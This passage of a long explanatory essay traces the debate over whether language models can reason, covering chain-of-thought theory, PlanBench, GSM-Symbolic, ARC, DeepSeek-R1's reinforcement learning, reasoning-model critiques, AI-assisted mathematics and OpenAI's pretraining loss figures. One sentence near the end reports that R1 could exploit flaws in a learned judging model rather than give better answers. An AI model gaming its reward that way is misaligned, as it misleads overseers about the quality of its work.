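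A year later, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input.

| Growth in written steps | Steps for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more, if anything |
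| Linear | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Quadratic | About 1 million | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. The proof requires a slightly modified transformer, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions. Transformers probably can't solve the hardest planning problems in polynomially many steps, but the same is true of ordinary computer programs.

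The architecture therefore limits what a transformer can compute when it answers at once, and chain of thought lifts that limit by using more computation. This shows what some transformer could do, but not that training will produce such a transformer or that a long chain of steps will be free of mistakes.

### Compounding errors

LeCun thought long answers were exactly where language models would fail. In 2023 he argued that they were "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer off every correct path. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

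(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004 percent chance. Training can make e smaller but never zero, so LeCun concluded that researchers needed models that do not generate text one token at a time.

Even if its assumptions hold, the formula sets no maximum length for an answer. The chance of a correct answer falls to one-half after 69 tokens if the error rate e is 0.01, and after 693 if e is 0.001. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore allows answers about ten times as long with the same chance of being correct.

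The formula also assumes that every token carries the same independent risk. In a proof or a program, most tokens are nearly certain given the earlier ones, and the risk is concentrated in a few decisions. If only 20 of 1,000 tokens carried a 1 percent risk and the others carried none, the answer would be correct 82 percent of the time. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked him whether the process might correct itself (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

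That question points to the most important assumption, which is that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a chance c of getting back on track at each token. If s is its chance of being on track now, its chance after one more token is

(1 − e) × s + c × (1 − s)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.09, this settles at c / (c + e), or 90 percent, as the answer gets longer. LeCun's formula is the special case where c is zero.

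Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, derived a limit of the same form, but they expected c to be tiny because they considered only recovery by luck. For the models of 2023 this was probably about right. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found them no better at checking plans than at making them. But a model could learn to check its work, so the argument describes how particular models behave and does not prove a limit of the architecture. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as questions to test by experiment. LeCun was still calling the models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

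### New combinations of familiar parts

The claim about matching had a longer history. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands got nearly all the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The networks had learned "walk twice" and "look twice", but the best of them got only about 1 percent of the new "jump" commands right.

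Those networks were small and not language models. In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a different kind of training could largely solve the problem. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, changing the words' meanings each time so that it had to infer them from a few examples. It then made very few errors on the "jump" test, though it still failed on sequences longer than those in its training. This is good evidence that a neural network can be systematic, but the improvement came from a new method, not scale.

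Dziri and colleagues looked for the same weakness in large language models. They used logic puzzles, a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and multiplication, which combines simple operations that the models could already do. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer.

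Lack of practice was only part of the explanation. The team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which made it nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions had the same result. Because networks sometimes learn a general rule late, the team also continued two training runs long after the scores had levelled off. These runs cost $90,000 in total and brought no improvement.

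The models often got the first and last digits of an answer right and the middle wrong. In 734 × 586 = 430,124, the final 4 depends only on 4 × 6, and the size of the answer is easy to estimate from the leading digits, so neither requires the full calculation. Problems that a model solved were much more likely than problems it got wrong to contain parts of calculations that had appeared in its training data. When GPT-3 correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, its written working contained at least one error 82 percent of the time.

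This is strong evidence that these models did not follow the method they wrote down. It is weaker evidence that matching was the cause, because Dziri and colleagues could not look inside the models, and problems with familiar chunks may also have been easier in other ways. It does not support the claim about architecture. The team noted that transformers can in theory express all the tasks it used, so these models failed because of what they had learned. They also said that other ways of writing out the steps might work better, and that they could not afford to test the largest models with more training.

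### Blocks in disguise

Kambhampati's group had a cleaner way to separate reasoning from memory. They changed a problem's words but kept its logic the same. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses a classic AI exercise in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks one at a time. The prompt gives all the rules, such as that the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on a red one. The shortest solution is to take the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. A program checks whether each plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal.

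The "Mystery" version has the same rules but gives actions and conditions misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". For a conventional planning program, the two versions are identical.

The table shows how many of 600 problems, with three to five blocks each, the models solved after seeing one worked example.

| Model | Plain version | Mystery version |
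|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 284 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |

Over four years, larger and better-trained models improved greatly on the plain version but hardly at all on the disguised one, Mystery. GPT-4 did slightly better on the plain version without a worked example than with one, producing 210 correct plans, and it solved one Mystery problem. The figures come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

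GPT-4 solved only 12 problems when random strings replaced the misleading names, so the names were not the only trouble. Chain of thought did not help much with the disguised problems either. With a prompt that showed how to track the blocks after every move, GPT-4 solved 214 plain problems and 54 disguised ones. Even a key for translating the Mystery terms back into blocks raised its score to just 10 percent.

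The theoretical limit on transformers cannot explain such failures, because puzzles with five blocks take very few steps to solve. It is enough to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The results fit the claim about matching much better, because the internet has plenty of text about stacking things and none about "feasting" on one object from another in a state of "harmony".

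Of 50 people who each tried one plain problem, 39 found a valid plan, but none tried the disguised version, so the comparison with people is less complete. People might also do much worse when "attack" means "pick up", though they would probably still solve more than one in 600.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models could still usefully suggest ideas. They took 50 plain problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a program point out the errors in each plan, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 fixed 41 of them, in fewer than four rounds on average. With the Mystery version, it fixed only five. Outside feedback can therefore provide much of the recovery from errors that LeCun's formula leaves out, but only where the model has a reasonable idea of what to try next.

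### Changed word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether success on grade-school mathematics was just as fragile. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Other versions added one or two conditions. A question about the price of a phone call, for instance, gained a further price cut after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills.

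A last set added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but a small Llama 3 model subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
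|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. The scores for new names and numbers don't support such a strong conclusion, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed and some of the other drops may be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected to the paper's statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, but with only 100 questions, a score of 87 percent could easily be off by three or four points. They accepted that the differences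 were not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

Objections of this kind cannot explain a fall from 95 to 63 percent. A better reply is that nearly every fact in a school problem matters, so a model may have learned to use them all. Some of the added remarks were also ambiguous. One question was how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think that the donations should count. The models' mistake on the kiwi problem is harder to excuse. The team asserted that a change of names would not confuse a child who understood the mathematics, but it gave no scores for people.

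These results are best read as evidence that the models were unreliable, and that scale was making them less so. The larger Gemma model did better than the smaller one on every version of the test, and GPT-4o did much better than either. But its 63 percent on grade-school arithmetic was still a poor score for one of the best models of 2024.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen

All these tests altered familiar material. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted problems that a system could not solve from memory. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new.

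His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a rule, such as filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving them requires little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting.

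GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Larger models had learned to pass all kinds of exams over the same four years, so the low ARC-AGI scores were some of the best evidence against the pure scaling claim. They also fitted Chollet's explanation that the exam results reflected skill gained from training data.

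Part of the difficulty may have had little to do with reasoning. A language model typically receives the grid as rows of digits, which makes shapes hard to recognize, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. By the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument, a model that knew the rule but got 1 percent of cells wrong would complete a 10-by-10 grid correctly only 37 percent of the time. That leaves most of the gap between 5 percent and a good score unexplained.

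Reasoning models have since solved nearly all of the original set (*PotARCin*, 2026), but the first big gains came from using an ordinary language model differently. Jeremy Berman reached 53 percent in 2024 by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones (Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*). The model could evidently help solve many puzzles that such models almost never solved alone, but, as with the blocks, it needed something else to check which of its ideas worked.

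## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models, and what is left of the reasoning objection

Berman and Kambhampati's group had both used outside programs to check a language model's ideas. Reasoning models use such a check during training instead, so that the model gets better at producing ideas that pass. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, but explained little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

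### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A simple program could check every answer by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code on test cases.

For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, with the reasoning first and the answer last. It picks its tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ. The checker gives each attempt a reward r, and the training program compares that reward with the rest of the group:

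A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training program makes every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to A, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

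DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 problems each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model had no solutions to imitate at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote. Its reasoning also grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Both length and accuracy jumped late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

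The longer answers included more checking and backtracking, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Checking and backtracking let a model recover from mistakes, a possibility that LeCun's formula leaves out. Published text seldom includes the writer's mistakes, so learning to predict it gives a model little practice at recovering from its own. Rewarding the final answer favours any habit that helps the model correct a failing attempt.

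The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on selected answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the largest supervised set at about 800,000 samples.

R1-Zero had the same number of parameters and the same pretraining as V3-Base, so the rise from 15.6 percent came from a new method rather than a bigger network or more human text. But the method also gave developers new things to scale, namely the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning and how long the model reasons about each question. Neither requires more human writing as long as there are problems that a program can check.

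### PlanBench and ARC again

Valmeekam and others in Kambhampati's group tested an early version of o1 on the block puzzles within weeks of its release. It solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the Mystery problems, where no earlier model had solved even 5 percent with an ordinary prompt. When random strings replaced the misleading names, it solved 37.3 percent. The group called this "a quantum improvement", but the model was still unreliable. It solved only 24 percent of the plain problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, and it produced plans for about half of the problems that had no solution.

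The disguised puzzles had been the group's best evidence that language models match remembered text, so the Mystery score matters more than the plain one. The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described earlier models as roughly "approximate retrievers" and said that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an approximate reasoner. Familiar words evidently still helped, since o1 scored 45 points lower when they were changed. A year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa and colleagues found GPT-5 competitive with a strong conventional planning program on standard problems. Disguising the problems still lowered its score, but by less than it had lowered older models' scores.

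In December 2024 OpenAI's next model, o3, scored far higher on ARC, where four years of larger models had raised the score only to 5 percent. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7 percent at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Using 172 times as much computation added only 12 points, so most of o3's gain over earlier models came with the cheaper setting.

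OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody tested a version without that practice. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the practice could not supply the answers but could have taught the format and the usual kinds of rule. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 53 percent on the same test at a medium setting and under 3 percent on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

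Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and took its success as confirmation that scaling up the earlier approach would never have produced this ability: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The evidence supports him on this point. His guess about how o3 worked has weaker support. He supposed that it searched through possible chains of thought, using a second model to judge them, and that it depended on reasoning examples labelled by experts. A month later, R1-Zero produced long, self-correcting reasoning without such a search or expert-labelled examples.

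ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for AI systems for about a year and a half. In the 2026 contest for programs that run offline, the best entry scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it using standard software that lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9 percent with a provider adapter, a different connection between the model and the test (EconoTimes, 2026). Because the same model's scores differed by 37 points between the two setups, it is risky to treat a low score as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

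### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known criticism of reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. It used four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

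The team compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As they neared this collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models only delay the collapse and run into "the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

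A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human co-author, Alex Lawsen, credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objected that the test counted an answer as a failure if the model stopped before listing every move, even if it had explained the pattern correctly. When asked for a short program instead, several models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs. The test also included river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero on them.

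The objection about impossible puzzles is plainly right, but the one about length is only partly right. At ten tokens a move, 1,023 moves take about 10,000 tokens, and the Claude model in the test could write 64,000. Writing them all out without a mistake is still hard. With an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a model would finish the list correctly only 36 percent of the time, and a patient person working by hand might do no better. Asking for a program instead avoids that problem, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized.

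In Apple's tests, a Claude model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Length cannot explain that result, so rarer puzzles may be harder for a model than longer ones, as the claim about matching would predict. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they left out the impossible crossings, reasoning models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

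The models of 2025 did collapse on long, exact procedures, but the claim of a fundamental limit did not hold up. The number of discs or travellers in a puzzle is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model can do, since a puzzle with eight discs can be harder than one with 100 pairs of travellers.

### New ability or better aim

Yue and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They accepted that reasoning models score higher and asked where the ability came from. They gave each problem to a model many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With a single attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models. With enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

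On this evidence, the training made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally, but made them lose some rarer ones. The base models also assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the solutions were not new to them. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Only distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, seemed to add new ways of reasoning.

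DeepSeek's formula shows why this is plausible. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing, so training has to begin with problems the base model sometimes gets right, but it can then move on to harder ones. A base model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 98 percent a step, it would complete the same solution 36 percent of the time. For a 200-step solution, the base model would need some 20 billion billion attempts. That solution would technically be among the base model's possible outputs, but in the same sense that any text is a possible output of a program that types letters at random.

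Another weakness of counting attempts is that a model with hundreds of tries can reach a correct number by bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts.

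Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had learned beforehand. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when the problems were just beyond their existing abilities and pretraining had covered the basics. Training on problems that were too easy only sharpened existing skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can also extend a model's abilities when training raises the difficulty in stages.

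Yue and colleagues' conclusion therefore probably holds for the training runs they examined, but not as a limit on the method. Their result also counts against the critics of 2022 to 2024. If base models could already solve so many problems in a few hundred attempts, pretraining had given them more reasoning ability than single-attempt tests revealed. Scaling had produced some of the ability, though a new method was needed to make it dependable.

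### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics suits this kind of training because answers are easy to check. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

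Open research problems have no known solution for a model to remember, so they are a better test than Olympiad problems, which a sceptic could say resemble earlier Olympiad problems. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6 it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the papers within days in *On mass-produced math*. The papers fully solved 63 percent of the problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in 11, using on average about as much computation as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others.

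One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but nobody had proved that any strip of fixed width within that range was free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

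Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search from an easier setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

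*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

In the count, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's release. These figures count against a popular reason for discounting the results, which is that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A counterexample can sometimes be found by searching through a great many cases, while a proof has to cover every case by argument.

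Some of the proofs use known techniques in new places. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favourite trick of his own in solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative" (Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026)). These proofs combine familiar parts in ways that nobody had tried, which Fodor and Pylyshyn, and later Lake and Baroni, said neural networks could not be relied on to do. If that counts as very sophisticated matching, so does much of what mathematicians do, and the objection no longer separates models from people.

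### What a program cannot check

Alpöge also tried to get a version of his proof that people could read, but it came to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that a reader will understand why it works. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find all sorts of new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's papers, if and when they understand them.

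Research proposals are even harder to check, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals that a Claude model had written, and let them discuss their disagreements. The team kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models available, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

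Newer models did not improve on that. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, and her post *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two of them scored near chance and a third below it. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by five points or more, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between their scores and the human figure is harder to attribute to luck. The test assumes that the researchers are right, and they could all be following a mistaken fashion. But a model that had simply absorbed the field's opinions from its papers should have agreed with them more often.

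These failures don't fit the old objection well. Its supporters expected models to break down on unfamiliar problems that require many steps of strict logic, but the models are now better at those than at judgements an experienced colleague makes in a few minutes. The failures support a narrower objection, that reasoning models are strongest where a program can check their work, and that nobody has shown their skill carries over reliably to everything else.

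Developers can try to fill the gap by training a second model to imitate human judgement and having it mark the answers. DeepSeek did this to judge R1's helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. It found that with more of these steps, R1 could start to exploit flaws in the second model instead of giving better answers.

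## 2024 to 2026: reports that pretraining had stalled, and the loss figures published later

Reasoning models improved because of what developers did after pretraining. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, three news organisations reported within a week of each other that pretraining was producing smaller and smaller improvements.

### The slowdown reports

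The Information reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was building to succeed GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used Orion said it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. One suggested cause was a shortage of good text, which OpenAI had tried to make up for with synthetic text that made Orion too much like older models. Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several laboratories. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery". Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble.

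Altman responded on social media that "there is no wall". In an interview with Lex Fridman released the same week, Amodei said he expected scaling to continue. Outsiders had little reliable evidence, because the reports relied on anonymous employees and everyone who spoke openly had a company to finance. That included Sutskever, who had reason to hope that ideas would matter more than size because his new company had much less money than its rivals.

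OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input as for GPT-4o and 15 times as much for output. On the 2024 AIME competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 percent, about four times GPT-4o's 9.3 percent. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3 percent. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months.

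GPT-4.5's modest improvement from a large increase in computation is roughly what the scaling law predicts. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the model's developers, records OpenAI's convention that each whole number in a GPT name stands for a hundredfold increase in computation. The half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 should then mean about a tenfold increase. In the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase halves the avoidable part of the loss, so a tenfold increase removes only about 30 percent of it.

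In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76 percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was much closer to a test of the claim that scaling alone would be enough than to a forecast that AI would stall, which is how newspapers sometimes cited it. It was also ambiguous, because reasoning models were six months old and a respondent could count them either as a current approach or as the new idea that scaling had needed.

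OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *New Scientist* concluded that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) collects these headlines and counts three such "walls" since Marcus's 2022 essay. But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5, although under OpenAI's naming convention "GPT-5" implied a hundred times as much as GPT-4.

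In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, though he had told Reuters a year earlier that it was the 2010s. He told Patel that the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its base models since GPT-3.5. Until then outsiders had judged pretraining from finished products, which also reflect post-training, prices and marketing. Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure for deciding when to slow down, and accepted that the figures would help competitors.

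The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The GPT-4.5 team had explained in their talk that this code is not on the internet, so a model is unlikely to have seen it in training, and that it was their best held-out test.

The table uses the approximate values listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right tokens.

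| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the right token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 |
| Major gains in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45 |
| A model that produced new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 |
| Further new abilities expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50 |

The losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94, mostly because code is easier to predict than prose. Pachocki expects the next abilities to appear at a loss close to a perplexity of 2, where the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

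The improvement from 40 to 47 percent, which took more than three years, has a large effect on longer passages because it multiplies with each token. Lowering the loss by 0.15 makes a passage of 100 tokens e^15 times more probable, or about three million times. These figures don't show which ability comes with which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted that relationship.

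Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. This period is the most useful part of the record for judging the 2024 reports. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss that OpenAI did not match until about GPT-5.5, in 2026. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

The employees who talked to The Information were right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, and the stall lasted longer than anyone could have known when the reports came out. But when OpenAI did train a much larger model, the loss fell, so the scaling law still held. In early 2025 OpenAI had a model that predicted text better, and gave it up because customers could get more from a smaller model with reasoning training. The obstacle was cost, and reasoning training had just made it cheaper to improve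 models without making them larger.

Raschka had said since 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, not plateauing, and he reads the same chart as evidence for this. The chart supports his view for 2026, but for most of 2025 it shows a plateau in the models OpenAI chose to build on.

### Why the loss fell again

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later rate.

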